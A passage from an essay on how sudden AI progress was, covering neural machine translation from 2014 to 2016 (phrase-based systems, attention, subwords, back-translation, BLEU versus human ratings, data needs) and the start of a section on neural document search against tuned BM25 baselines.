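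R-CNN also had far more labelled data. Its network first trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs and then on PASCAL VOC, which had about 22,000 in total, including the test photographs. As a rough guide to the value of such data, two other teams' systems in ImageNet's own detection task gained 1.3 and 3.4 points when they added the classification photographs to their training data. Gains of that size would explain only a small part of a 12-point gain, but R-CNN may have benefited more because the extra labels shaped its features. The jumps in classification and detection are therefore not independent, because R-CNN reused both the kind of network and the training photographs that had produced the jump in classification.

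## Machine translation from 2014 to 2016, year by year

Neural networks took over machine translation later than image recognition. In 2014, a translator built entirely from neural networks still scored below the best engineered systems. At the 2016 WMT, the field's main yearly contest, a neural system from the University of Edinburgh beat the best engineered English-to-German entry by 3.6 BLEU points. On the one test set that allows a comparison over several years, it was about two years ahead of the earlier trend.

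### How phrase-based translation works

Phrase-based translation assembles a sentence from short pieces. Before any translating starts, a program goes through millions of translated sentence pairs, works out which words correspond, and builds a phrase table, a list of word sequences with their possible translations and probabilities. To translate a new sentence, the system then does the following:

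1. It cuts the source sentence into pieces that appear in the phrase table.
2. It builds candidate translations from left to right, trying different translations and orders, and keeps only the most promising.
3. It scores each candidate and picks the highest.

The score is a weighted sum of features:

score = λ₁h₁ + λ₂h₂ + λ₃h₃ + …

Each h is a feature, such as the logarithm of the phrase table's probability, and each λ is its weight. Another feature comes from a language model, which estimates how likely the candidate's words are to follow one another in the target language. In an example from the conference tutorial *Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Cho and Manning, 2016), the language model has a weight of 1.9 and the translation probability 1.0. Suppose one candidate has log probabilities of −10 for the language model and −4 for translation, and another has −9 and −5.5. The weighted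 totals are −23.0 and −22.6, so the system picks the second, which reads better but matches the source less closely.

A tuning program fits the weights, but people design the features. Edinburgh's phrase-based systems generally had 500 to 1,000 features, according to *Edinburgh's Statistical Machine Translation Systems for WMT16* (Williams, Sennrich and colleagues, 2016). Some counted deleted words or penalised particular kinds of reordering.

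The method's main weakness is that it uses little context. The phrase table gives a phrase the same probability whatever surrounds it, and the language model usually uses only the previous four words. This causes trouble with German, which often puts part of the verb at the end. Sennrich (2016), in *Neural Machine Translation*, cites a long German sentence whose last word means "doubled". Edinburgh's phrase-based system produced "Our digital lives are lively, strong, and to be successful, doubled", while its neural system correctly moved the verb forward, producing "have doubled the need".

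Edinburgh also built syntax-based systems, which use grammar rules to construct each translation as a sentence tree. A parser first analyses the target-language side of the training data, and a program then extracts the rules. The English-to-German system finished joint first at WMT in 2015, so it is a strong baseline for the neural systems that followed.

### Neural parts inside engineered systems

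Neural networks were first used in translation as components of phrase-based systems. A traditional language model counts word sequences, but most sequences never occur in its training text. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10¹⁵ three-word sequences. A neural language model represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar words, so training on one word also improves predictions for words like it. By 2006, researchers were adding such models to phrase-based systems, either as an extra feature or to rescore finished candidate translations.

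In 2014 Devlin and colleagues published a joint model, which predicts the next word of a translation from the preceding translated words and nearby source words. Edinburgh used such a model, with a window of 15 source words, in its 2016 phrase-based system for English to Romanian. Removing it lowered the score from 26.8 to 26.5, and removing an ordinary neural language model instead lowered it to 26.6. Both drops are small, but the system had three other language models to compensate.

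Edinburgh's syntax-based English-to-German system also used a neural language model and a neural parser for the English, so the "engineered" side of the 2016 comparison was partly learned. The gap between this system and the neural one measures the benefit of replacing the whole pipeline with one network, which is smaller than the total contribution of neural networks to translation.

### The encoder-decoder and the English-French scores of 2014

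Robert Allen trained a single network to translate as early as 1987, using about 3,300 English-Spanish sentence pairs with a vocabulary of 31 English words and 40 Spanish ones. It averaged 1.3 word errors per sentence on 33 test sentences. Kalchbrenner and Blunsom presented a modern all-neural system in 2013, and two groups developed the encoder-decoder in 2014.

An encoder-decoder consists of two recurrent networks. The encoder reads the source sentence one word at a time and updates a list of numbers after each word. The final list serves as a summary of the sentence. The decoder starts from this summary and produces the translation one word at a time, taking each word it has chosen as input for the next choice, until it produces an end marker. The probability of a translation T of a source sentence S is the product of the probabilities of its words:

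p(T | S) = p(y₁ | S) × p(y₂ | y₁, S) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, S) × …

Here y₁ is the first word of the translation, y₂ the second, and so on. Training adjusts both networks together to raise the probability of each word in the human translation. In principle, the model solves the context problem, because every word choice depends on the whole source sentence and everything translated so far. It also no longer needs separately built features. The search is similar to the older one, since the system still keeps a short list of the best partial translations.

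*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) used a pair of LSTMs, recurrent networks designed for long sequences, to translate from English to French. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (Cho and colleagues, 2014) used a similar pair of networks for the narrower task of scoring the entries in a phrase table. The combined system's score comes from a survey, *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (2017).

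| System, WMT 2014 English to French | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Phrase-based baseline | 33.3 |
| Phrase-based, with neural scores for phrases | 34.5 |
| LSTM encoder-decoder alone | 34.8 |
| Phrase-based, with the LSTM reranking its 1,000 best candidates | 36.5 |

The encoder-decoder beat the baseline by 1.5 points, but the baseline was weak. Cho and colleagues' baseline, which also scored 33.3, was built from Moses, a free translation toolkit, with its default settings. Sutskever and colleagues described even the reranked score of 36.5 as "close to the previous best result", so the encoder-decoder alone was nearly two points below the record, or perhaps more. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) overstated the encoder-decoder's score by describing it as matching the best published results from non-neural systems.

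The network still deserved to be taken seriously because it came within a few points of a mature method without any hand-designed translation features. It did so even though it lost points whenever the reference translation contained a word outside its fixed vocabulary. But someone who wanted the best French translations in 2014 would have used it to rerank a phrase-based system's output.

### Attention

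The encoder has to fit every sentence into a summary of the same size. Sennrich reports that this lowers translation quality on long sentences. Sutskever and colleagues fed in the source sentence backwards, which helped somewhat, and reported no difficulty with long sentences.

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio removed the bottleneck in 2014 with a method called attention. Their encoder keeps a separate list of numbers, hⱼ, for each source word j. It reads the sentence in both directions, so each list reflects the words on both sides. Before producing word i of the translation, the decoder compares its current state, sᵢ₋₁, with every source word and calculates a weighted average:

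eᵢⱼ = v · tanh(W sᵢ₋₁ + U hⱼ)

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) ÷ Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

Training sets the values of v, W and U. The first line gives each source word a relevance score, the second turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the third uses the weights to average the words' lists. If three source words have scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first gets a weight of about 79% and the others about 11% each. The decoder uses cᵢ to help choose its next word, then calculates new weights for the word after that.

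Attention is similar to the word alignments in phrase-based translation, which link each translated word to its source. A phrase-based system computes the alignments in advance, whereas a neural system learns attention together with the rest of the model. Attention weights don't always correspond to a sensible alignment, because information also reaches the decoder by other routes.

### Mixed results in 2015

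How strong neural translation looked in 2015 depended on the contest. At IWSLT, a workshop on spoken-language translation, Luong and Manning's neural system scored 30.85 on English-to-German TED talks, 4.7 points above the runner-up's 26.18.

Neural systems were less impressive on news. Sennrich's *Neural Machine Translation* (2018) describes the University of Montreal's system as competitive at WMT that year. But on newstest2013, the contest's test set from two years earlier, a Montreal system scored 18.9 from English to German, while Edinburgh's phrase-based system scored 20.8 and its syntax-based system scored 22.0.

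The subject matter may explain part of the difference, since talks use simpler language than newspapers. The competing systems may also have been weaker at IWSLT. Edinburgh built a phrase-based system for that contest, although its syntax-based system scored 1.2 points higher on newstest2013. But a difference of that size would explain only about a quarter of Luong and Manning's lead. The large gain therefore came a year earlier for talks than for news.

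### Rare words and text in one language

Neural systems still had two problems. The first was limited vocabulary. The decoder needs a separate output for every word it can produce, so researchers limited it to the most common words. Cho and colleagues' network had a vocabulary of only 15,000 words in each language. In an example from Sennrich's 2018 slides, the network with attention translated "The indoor temperature is very pleasant" into German with a placeholder for an unknown word in place of "indoor temperature". A later network, which looked up unknown words in a dictionary, wrote "Innenpool" ("indoor pool") instead.

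Subword units solve this by splitting rare words into smaller parts. Edinburgh adapted byte pair encoding, a compression method from 1994:

1. Split every word in the training text into single characters.
2. Find the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often and merge it into a new symbol.
3. Repeat until the list of symbols reaches the desired size.

In Sennrich's example, "indoor" is split into six letters when the list has 300 symbols, into "in+do+or" with 1,300, and into "in+door" with 10,300. With 50,300, it is a single symbol. Common words become single symbols while rare ones stay in pieces, so the network can produce a word such as "Innentemperatur" by combining parts in the list.

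Subwords raised a network's BLEU score modestly, from 22.0 to 22.8 for English to German and from 19.1 to 20.4 for English to Russian. The engineered systems scored 24.4 and 24.3. BLEU probably undervalues the improvement, because rare words make up a small share of the text but often carry much of its meaning. Splitting Finnish words into subwords also improved an engineered system, raising the score of Edinburgh's phrase-based Finnish-to-English system from 22.2 to 23.4.

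The second problem was that neural systems learned only from translated sentence pairs. Engineered systems had always trained their language models on text in the target language too, which is far more plentiful. *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016) reports that the contest supplied 187 million sentences of German news. Edinburgh's neural system had 4.2 million English-German sentence pairs. Simply combining a neural translator with a separate language model had barely helped.

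Researchers at Edinburgh responded with back-translation. To improve a system that translates English into German, they translated ordinary German sentences into English with another neural system and added the resulting pairs to the training data. The English may be clumsy, but the system still learns to produce German from sentences that people wrote.

Back-translation had a large effect. In one comparison from 2015, it raised the score of a group of four networks from 23.6 to 26.5. The syntax-based system scored 24.4 on the same test, so the neural system went from 0.8 points behind the engineered one to 2.1 points ahead. Giving the networks the German sentences with a blank in place of the English raised their score only to 24.6. The comparison seems fair, since back-translation let the networks use a kind of data that their rivals already had.

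### What produced the 2016 lead

Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016), in *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16*, built their contest entry in steps and scored each version on the 2015 and 2016 test sets. The next table compares these versions with Edinburgh's 2016 syntax-based system, which scored 24.5 on the 2015 set and 30.6 on the 2016 set.

| English to German, parts added in order | 2015 test | Lead over syntax-based | 2016 test | Lead over syntax-based |
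|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with attention and subwords | 22.4 | −2.1 | 26.8 | −3.8 |
| Back-translation | 25.8 | +1.3 | 31.6 | +1.0 |
| Averaging four saved versions | 27.5 | +3.0 | 33.1 | +2.5 |
| Right-to-left rescoring | 28.1 | +3.6 | 34.2 | +3.6 |

The averaging step, or ensembling, combines the word probabilities from four copies of the network saved at different points in a single training run. Independent runs would probably have helped more, but the group lacked the computing power. In the last step, networks trained to write the translation from right to left rescore the 50 best candidates from the ordinary networks, which sometimes produced words that fitted the preceding ones regardless of the source sentence.

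Back-translation accounts for 4.8 of the 7.4 points gained on the 2016 test, or about two-thirds. Averaging adds 1.5 and right-to-left rescoring adds 1.1. Subwords were already in the first version, so the table doesn't show their effect. The earlier experiment suggests they added a little under a point, although their effect may have been different in the newer system.

The basic encoder-decoder design with attention was therefore not enough to win. With subwords but without back-translation, the network would also have lost to Edinburgh's phrase-based system, which scored 28.4 on the 2016 test. A neural entry from New York University and Montreal scored 30.8, 0.2 points above the syntax-based system.

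A single network with back-translation led the syntax-based system by only 1.0 to 1.3 points, and the rest of the lead came from combining several networks. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, by contrast, one network would have won easily on its own.

Back-translation also took a lot of computing time. Sennrich and colleagues could translate about 200,000 sentences a day on one graphics card, so the 3.6 million extra pairs for English to German would take one card about 18 days.

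Human judges ranked Edinburgh's neural systems first or tied for first in five of the eight translation directions it entered. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) notes that Google and other organisations soon adopted the approach, although small amounts of training data remained one of its difficulties.

### How far ahead of the trend was the 2016 system?

WMT uses new articles every year, so the winning scores from different years are not comparable. Edinburgh's 2015 phrase-based system, for example, scored 20.8 on the 2013 articles and 28.3 on the 2016 ones.

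Sennrich's 2016 slides avoid the problem by giving scores for English-to-German systems from several years, all on the 2013 test. All the systems are from Edinburgh except the 2015 neural system, which is from Montreal.

| BLEU on newstest2013 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 20.3 | 20.9 | 20.8 | 21.5 |
| Syntax-based | 19.4 | 20.2 | 22.0 | 22.1 |
| Neural | – | – | 18.9 | 24.7 |

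The best score rose from 20.3 in 2013 to 22.0 in 2015, or 0.85 points a year. The neural system then gained 2.7 points in one year. At the old rate, that gain would have taken 3.2 years, so the system was 2.2 years ahead of the trend.

The 2013 test may favour the neural system slightly, because Sennrich and colleagues used it or the 2014 test to decide when to stop training. But this can't explain the neural system's lead over the syntax-based system, because the lead was 2.6 points on the 2013 test and 3.6 points on the 2016 articles, which neither system's developers had seen.

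A longer comparison suggests faster improvement in earlier years. In *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?* (2014), Graham, Baldwin and colleagues ran a then-current system on the 2007 English-to-German test. It scored 23.6, compared with 14.6 for the best system in 2007. If the newer system dates from 2014, the gain was about 1.3 points a year.

The same system also translated the 2012 test and scored 18.7, against 17.2 for the best 2012 entry. That is a gain of only about 0.75 points a year, close to the rate in Edinburgh's series. Progress may have slowed after 2012. The 2007 result may also be too high, because those articles and their translations had been public for years and could have been in the newer system's training data. Graham and colleagues instead conclude that the 2012 test was harder. Their human raters found almost no improvement in this language pair between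 2007 and 2012, which is another reason not to rely heavily on the faster rate.

The next table applies each rate to the 2016 result.

| Earlier trend | Points a year | 2016 gain in years of progress | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh's best system, 2013–2015 | 0.85 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Edinburgh's phrase-based system only, 2013–2015 | 0.25 | 15.6 | 14.6 |
| 2007 test, 2007–2014 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
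| 2012 test, 2012–2014 | 0.75 | 3.6 | 2.6 |

Three of the four estimates are between one and three years. The exception leaves out the syntax-based systems, which makes the earlier progress smaller and the gain larger, since the neural system is then 3.9 points above the previous year's score. That omission alone turns an unremarkable lead into a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. It is easy to make because the version of the chart in Sennrich's 2018 slides shows only phrase-based and neural systems, which look like a nearly flat line followed by a jump.

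The estimate also depends on ensembling and rescoring. If a single network had led the syntax-based system by 1.0 to 1.3 points on the 2013 test, as it did on the two later tests, it would have scored between 23.1 and 23.4. That is only about half a year ahead of the trend of 0.85 points a year.

### Progress below the record

The best score in Edinburgh's series rose by 2.7 points between 2015 and 2016, but the best neural score rose by 5.8. The first 3.1 points of that gain only brought neural systems level with the 2015 record, so they don't appear in a chart of the best scores. Neural translation had been improving quickly for at least a year, but such a chart makes it look as if it arrived suddenly in 2016.

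The figure of 5.8 points may be too high. It compares systems from two laboratories, and Montreal's score of 18.9, which is 3.1 points below Edinburgh's syntax-based system, is hard to reconcile with Montreal's competitive results at WMT 2015. The score may belong to a simpler version than the one Montreal entered. Edinburgh's own experiments are more reliable evidence because the same group added the parts one at a time. They also show neural scores rising by several points, from below those of the engineered systems to above them.

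The change also looks more gradual in those experiments than in the yearly contest results. By the end of 2015, a group of neural networks in Edinburgh's back-translation work already scored 2.1 points higher than Edinburgh's syntax-based system. A researcher who followed the papers as well as the contest could have expected a neural win in 2016, though perhaps not by 3.6 points.

Deeper networks, better training settings and slightly more data then helped raise Edinburgh's neural score on the 2013 test to 26.0 in 2017. That gain of 1.3 points exceeded the old rate of 0.85 points a year, but a single year's result is only weak evidence that translation had begun to improve faster.

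## Where the translation gain depended on language, data and evaluation

Edinburgh's lead in 2016 was measured in BLEU for one language direction, English to German, with millions of training sentences. Other researchers varied the language, the amount of data and the evaluation method, and found that neural systems usually wrote more fluent sentences but had a smaller advantage in conveying the meaning. Early neural systems trained on little data did much worse than phrase-based ones.

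### Counting corrections on TED talks

BLEU can penalise a good translation for using different words from the reference. Bentivogli, Bisazza and colleagues (2016), in *Neural versus Phrase-Based Machine Translation Quality*, instead counted corrections made to the translations. They used the English-to-German TED talks from IWSLT 2015, the contest that Luong and Manning's neural system had won.

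Five professional translators corrected each system's output for 600 sentences, changing as little as possible to get fluent German with the right meaning. Each translator corrected 120 sentences from every system, so a strict translator could not disadvantage just one system. The edit rate is the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, plus the number of blocks of words moved, divided by the length of the corrected text. The table gives this rate first against the correction of the system's own output, then against the closest available correction.

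| System | BLEU | Edit rate, own correction | Edit rate, closest correction | Extra single-language text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 31.1 | 21.1% | 16.2% | none |
| Edinburgh, phrase-based and syntax-based combined | 25.3 | 28.0% | 21.8% | 3.1 billion words |
| Karlsruhe, phrase-based | 25.8 | 29.0% | 22.7% | 2.4 billion words |
| Heidelberg, hierarchical phrase-based | 24.6 | 29.9% | 23.4% | 854 million words |

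On the last measure, the neural system needed 26% fewer edits than its best rival. It had this lead even though the Karlsruhe and Heidelberg systems already used neural networks to rescore their candidate translations, and it was the only system that used no extra monolingual text. But it averaged eight networks, and a single network would probably have had a smaller lead.

The largest difference was in word order. Translators had to move 173 blocks of words in the neural output and 354 in Edinburgh's. The number of misplaced verbs fell by 70%, from 116 to 35. The neural system was hardly better at placing "nicht" ("not"), whose position depends on what the speaker is denying.

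Much of the gain came from choosing better words and word endings rather than from handling a peculiarity of German, so it should extend to other languages too. Moved blocks account for only about 1.6 of the 6.9 points between the two systems' edit rates in the first column. That figure understates the effect of word order, because a word that was both misplaced and wrong counts as a different kind of edit.

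Bentivogli and colleagues put the reduction in wrong word endings at 19%, but this figure compares the share of each system's edits that involved endings. The neural system also needed fewer edits overall, so the reduction per 100 words was larger. It made about 3.0 ending errors per 100 words, compared with 4.6 for Edinburgh's system, a reduction of 35%.

The neural system did better than the other systems at every sentence length, but its lead shrank on long sentences. Its edit rate was 15% worse for sentences of more than 35 words than for those of 26 to 35 words, while the other systems' rates worsened by about 8% on average.

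### The 2016 human rankings

WMT's official results depend on human judges, mostly researchers from the competing teams. In 2016, judges saw a source sentence and a reference translation, and ranked up to five anonymous machine translations from best to worst. Bojar and colleagues used these rankings to score each system by how often judges preferred it to others, and treated systems as tied when the difference could be due to chance.

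According to the organisers' slides, WMT's *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation* (2016), Edinburgh's neural systems had the highest score in five of their eight translation directions and came first, counting ties, in seven. They won outright in both directions between English and German and between English and Czech, and tied for first in both Romanian directions and from Russian to English. Edinburgh did not enter a neural system for Finnish or Turkish, so these results cover only four of the six languages paired with English.

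For English to German, the human scores give a different picture of the lead from BLEU.

| English to German, 2016 | BLEU | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh, neural | 34.2 | 0.49 |
| New York and Montreal, neural | 30.8 | 0.17 |
| Edinburgh, syntax-based | 30.6 | 0.29 |
| Edinburgh, phrase-based | 28.4 | −0.26 |

Edinburgh's neural system beat the syntax-based system by 3.6 BLEU points, and the syntax-based system beat the phrase-based one by 2.2. On the human scale, the first gap was much smaller than the second, at 0.20 against 0.55. Judges also preferred the syntax-based system to the New York and Montreal network, although the syntax-based system had a slightly lower BLEU score. The human scores reflect how often judges preferred a system, not by how much, so they can't replace BLEU as a measure of how far apart two systems are. But BLEU seems to have undervalued the syntax-based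 system, and the 3.6-point lead over it probably overstates how much better Edinburgh's neural translations were.

BLEU was even less reliable for English to Russian. Human judges clearly preferred a rule-based system, the oldest kind of engineered translator, from the company PROMT. It scored 0.79, against 0.30 for the next best system and 0.26 for Edinburgh's neural system, yet its BLEU score was well below the neural system's. In a separate evaluation, online crowd workers also put PROMT first, with 69.0 out of 100 against 63.8 for the runner-up and 63.2 for Edinburgh's system. PROMT's rule-based system did not win in other directions. It tied for fifth place from English to German and finished behind Edinburgh's system from Russian to English.

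The crowd workers also scored translations into English separately for adequacy and fluency. Adequacy was how well a translation conveyed the meaning of the reference, while fluency was the quality of the English, which they judged without seeing the reference. The next table compares Edinburgh's neural system with the best rival on each measure.

| Into English from | Adequacy, neural | Adequacy, best rival | Fluency, neural | Fluency, best rival |
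|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 75.4 | 72.6 | 78.7 | 69.3 |
| German | 75.8 | 72.7 | 77.5 | 72.7 |
| Romanian | 71.2 | 73.9 | 71.9 | 66.7 |
| Russian | 71.1 | 74.2 | 74.3 | 72.2 |

The neural system was the most fluent in all four directions but conveyed the meaning best in only two. When translating from Romanian, it scored almost the same on adequacy as Edinburgh's phrase-based system (71.0) but 6.3 points higher on fluency. The official rankings do not separate adequacy from fluency. They also left out sentences longer than 30 words, which may have helped the neural systems slightly.

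### Google's claim of 60% fewer errors

Google announced its own neural translator in September 2016. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) claims that the new system made more than 60% fewer errors than the phrase-based system Google was using at the time. That figure is based on quality ratings rather than a count of errors. For each translation direction, Google drew 500 sentences at random from Wikipedia and news websites. People fluent in both languages compared translations by the old system, the new system and a human side by side, rating each from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

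The percentages match the share of the gap between the old system and the human translators that the new system closed:

share of gap closed = (neural − phrase-based) ÷ (human − phrase-based)

| Direction | Phrase-based | Neural | Human | Share of gap closed | Share of distance to 6 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.885 | 5.428 | 5.504 | 87% | 49% |
| English to French | 4.932 | 5.295 | 5.496 | 64% | 34% |
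| English to Chinese | 4.035 | 4.594 | 4.987 | 58% | 28% |
| Spanish to English | 4.872 | 5.187 | 5.372 | 63% | 28% |
| French to English | 5.046 | 5.343 | 5.404 | 83% | 31% |
| Chinese to English | 3.694 | 4.263 | 4.636 | 60% | 25% |

The last column uses a perfect score as the target instead of the human score, which puts the reduction between a quarter and a half. Neither version is a count of errors, and the one based on the human score depends heavily on how strictly the raters judged the human translations. If they had scored the French-to-English human translations 0.2 points higher, the 83% would have been 53%.

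Still, ratings improved in all six directions, by 0.3 to 0.6 points, and the baseline was a working commercial system. Each neural system was a single network, so averaging several networks did not inflate the gain. But the test suited neural translation in other ways, because the sentences were isolated and fairly simple, and Google had 100 to 1,000 times as much training data as WMT provides for a language pair.

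Google also reported BLEU scores for English to French on the public WMT test from 2014. The best phrase-based system scored 37.0, a single neural network 38.95 and eight averaged networks 40.35. The raters gave the averaged networks 4.46, the phrase-based system 3.87 and the human references 4.82, so the neural system closed 62% of that gap too. Training the networks further to increase BLEU directly raised the score by 0.8 points to 41.16 but made no visible difference to the raters, whose average slipped to 4.44.

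The neural gain was larger from English to German, where the score rose from 20.7 to 24.6 with a single network and to 26.3 with eight. However, the baseline was a phrase-based system, and by 2015 syntax-based systems were stronger in this direction.

Some of Google's published examples show the same weakness that the crowd workers' scores suggest. Given an English sentence about events that had "unnerved" foreign investors, the neural system wrote in fluent French that the events had attracted them. The raters gave this translation a 2 and the phrase-based one a 5.

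### How much data neural translation needed

Koehn and Knowles measured how the two methods improved with more data when translating from English to Spanish. They trained systems on 386 million words of English text with Spanish translations, then repeatedly halved the amount down to 1/1,024 of it. They also built phrase-based systems with a large language model trained on two billion words of additional Spanish text. The table shows some of the scores, which Khayrallah and Koehn (2018) give for every size in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*.

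| English words in training | Neural | Phrase-based | Phrase-based with large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 1.6 | 16.4 | 21.8 |
| 3 million | 14.7 | 21.2 | 26.2 |
| 12 million | 22.4 | 23.5 | 27.9 |
| 24 million | 25.7 | 24.7 | 28.6 |
| 96 million | 29.2 | 26.9 | 29.6 |
| 193 million | 30.3 | 27.8 | 30.1 |
| 386 million | 31.1 | 28.6 | 30.4 |

When trained on the least data, the neural system produced fluent Spanish unrelated to the English. Koehn and Knowles estimate that it overtook the ordinary phrase-based system at about 15 million words of training data. Its lead then grew to at most 2.5 points, but the last doubling of the data did not increase it.

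The neural system needed between 96 and 193 million words to overtake the phrase-based system with the large language model, and finished only 0.7 points ahead. This comparison is harder on the neural system because it did not use the extra Spanish text, which back-translation would have let it do.

The kind of text also mattered. Koehn and Knowles trained neural and phrase-based German-to-English systems on five kinds of text (law, medicine, computing, the Koran and film subtitles) and tested each system on all five. When the training and test texts were of the same kind, the neural systems scored higher on two kinds and the phrase-based systems on three. When the kinds differed, the phrase-based systems scored higher in 17 of 20 combinations, though most of these scores were too low for either method to be useful.

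The two methods also failed differently. Given a German subtitle meaning "Look around you", a phrase-based system trained on medical text left some German words untranslated, which a reader would notice at once. A neural system trained on the Koran wrote "Take heed of your own souls", which a reader might mistake for a correct translation.

Rare words were less of a problem than researchers had expected. Koehn and Knowles compared a neural and a phrase-based system with equal BLEU scores. The neural system correctly translated 60% of words absent from its training data, against 53% for the phrase-based one. The neural system also left out more of the source words, an estimated 5.9% compared with 3.5%. In their English-to-Spanish test, the phrase-based system did better on sentences of 60 or more subword units, and beyond 80 units the neural translations were much too short.

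Adding data could even make neural systems worse. Khayrallah and Koehn doubled the training data of two German-to-English systems by adding unfiltered web text. The phrase-based system's score rose from 24.0 to 25.2, while the neural system's fell from 27.2 to 17.3. Much of the drop probably came from German sentences paired with copies of themselves instead of English translations. When the researchers added such pairs equal to 5% of the clean data, the neural score fell to 17.6, while the phrase-based score barely changed. The neural network had apparently learned to copy its input.

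### A network with the wrong settings

In *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, Sennrich and Zhang (2019) pointed out that Koehn and Knowles had used neural settings suited to large datasets at every data size. This left the neural system, rather than the baseline, undertuned in the low-data experiments. Sennrich and Zhang ran a similar comparison on German-to-English TED talks, improving the neural system in steps.

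| German to English, changes added in order | 100,000 words | 3.2 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 15.9 | 26.6 |
| Neural, settings close to Koehn and Knowles's | 0.0 | 25.7 |
| Newer network design and training methods | 7.2 | 31.9 |
| Smaller vocabulary and batches | 12.4 | 32.0 |
| Stronger dropout | 15.9 | 33.6 |
| Other tuning | 16.6 | 32.8 |

With 100,000 words of training data (about 5,000 sentences), the newer design and training methods added 7.2 points, and adapting the settings to a small dataset added 9.4. Of those settings, vocabulary size made the largest difference. A network can't learn much about a subword unit it sees only a few times, so Sennrich and Zhang split rare units into smaller pieces, reducing the English vocabulary from about 14,000 units to 2,000. Stronger dropout, which included hiding whole words at random during training, added another 3.5 points.

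With 3.2 million words, the newer methods alone put the neural system 5.3 points ahead, and the settings mattered much less. Koehn and Knowles's result at that size was therefore out of date mainly because neural networks had since improved, but their result for very small datasets also depended on poor settings.

A better phrase-based system might have erased the neural system's 0.7-point lead at 100,000 words. Sennrich and Zhang searched for a better design for the network, but for the phrase-based system they only optimised the feature weights automatically. The 6.2-point lead at 3.2 million words is much less likely to be overturned. They also applied the settings chosen for German, unchanged, to a Korean-to-English dataset of 2.3 million words. The neural score rose from 2.9 to 10.4, compared with 6.6 for the phrase-based system, so the improvement did not depend on tuning to one language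 pair.

### Which gains were consistent

The most reliable gain was in fluency. It appeared in all four directions that the crowd workers scored, and the improvement in German word order is further evidence of it. Accuracy improved for translation into English from German and Czech, but in 2016 it did not improve from Romanian or Russian. BLEU combines fluency and accuracy in one score, and it was also an inaccurate measure of rival rule-based and syntax-based systems, so a lead in BLEU points is a poor guide to how much more a reader could rely on the translation.

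Neural translation's need for millions of translated sentences was mostly temporary. In 2017, someone with only a few million words of translated text had good reason to keep a phrase-based system, but by 2019 they had good reason to switch to a neural one. The jump therefore came later for languages with little data than for German or French. An average over many languages would have risen more gradually than the English-to-German record, even if each language improved suddenly.

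## Document search: neural gains that a tuned baseline removed

Researchers in document search had far less labelled data than the builders of large translation systems, yet many reported that neural networks improved their results. They measured most of these gains against weak keyword systems. On the standard test collection, a carefully tuned keyword method from 2004 beat nearly all the neural systems published by the end of 2018. In 2019, the language model BERT produced larger gains, which remained when researchers compared it with strong baselines.

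### How keyword search scores a document

A search system gives every document in a collection a score for a query and lists the highest-scoring documents first. Most of the test collections come from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. Each collection contains documents, topics, and human judgements of which documents are relevant to each topic. One topic has the title "Black Bear Attacks", followed by a one-sentence description and a paragraph of detail. Researchers usually give the system only the title as its query.

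BM25, the standard keyword formula, adds up a contribution from each query word:

score = Σ ln(N ÷ n) × f(k₁ + 1) ÷ (f + k₁(1 − b + bL))

Here N is the number of documents in the collection, n the number that contain the word, f the number of times it occurs in this document, and L the document's length divided by the average length. The logarithm (shown in its simplest form) gives rare words more weight. The setting k₁ controls how quickly repetitions stop adding to the score, and b controls the penalty for long documents.

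Suppose that in a collection of 500,000 articles, 50,000 contain "black", 5,000 contain "bear" and 10,000 contain "attacks". The words' weights are then 2.3, 4.6 and 3.9. With k₁ = 1 and b = 0.5, an article of average length that contains "bear" three times and the other words once scores 2.3 + 4.6 × 1.5 + 3.9 = 13.1. An article twice as long with the same counts of these words would score 11.1.

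BM25 does not count related words as matches. For the query "black bear attacks", an average-length article about a black bear that mauled two campers scores 6.9 if it never uses the word "attacks". An article that mentions Black Monday, a bear market and attacks on the central bank scores 10.8.

Query expansion reduces this problem. A common version, RM3, runs the search once, finds words typical of the top results, adds them to the query and searches again. If it adds "mauled" (found in 500 articles) and "campers" (found in 1,000), and gives all five words a weight of 0.2, the article about the campers scores 4.0 and the one about the bear market scores 2.2. RM3 has three settings of its own: how many top results to use, how many words to add, and how much weight to leave on the original query.

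Rankings are usually scored by average precision (AP). Each relevant document has a precision, which is the share of documents up to and including its position that are relevant. AP is the average of these shares over all the relevant documents. If a topic has two relevant documents and the system ranks them first and fourth, the AP is (1/1 + 2/4) ÷ 2 = 0.75. The scores below are averages over many topics.

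### Ten years of improvements that did not add up

*Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) examined a decade of search experiments from two leading conferences. Dozens of papers reported improvements, often statistically significant, but the study found little evidence that search had improved overall. The baselines were often worse than the median system from the original TREC evaluation, so a new method could easily beat its baseline without coming near the best existing system.

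*Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a short companion paper by the same group (Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues), plots scores by year for 108 papers from 1998 to 2008, with a line from each paper's baseline score to its improved score. If the improvements had accumulated, both ends of the lines would have risen over the years. Ten successive gains of 5%, for example, would take a score from 0.20 to 0.33. On most collections neither end rose. Scores did rise on one task, finding the key web pages on a topic, so the method could detect progress.

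Terrier, a free search system released in 2005, scored 0.248 on one of these collections with BM25 and query expansion. That beat all but four of the results researchers had published on the collection since its release.

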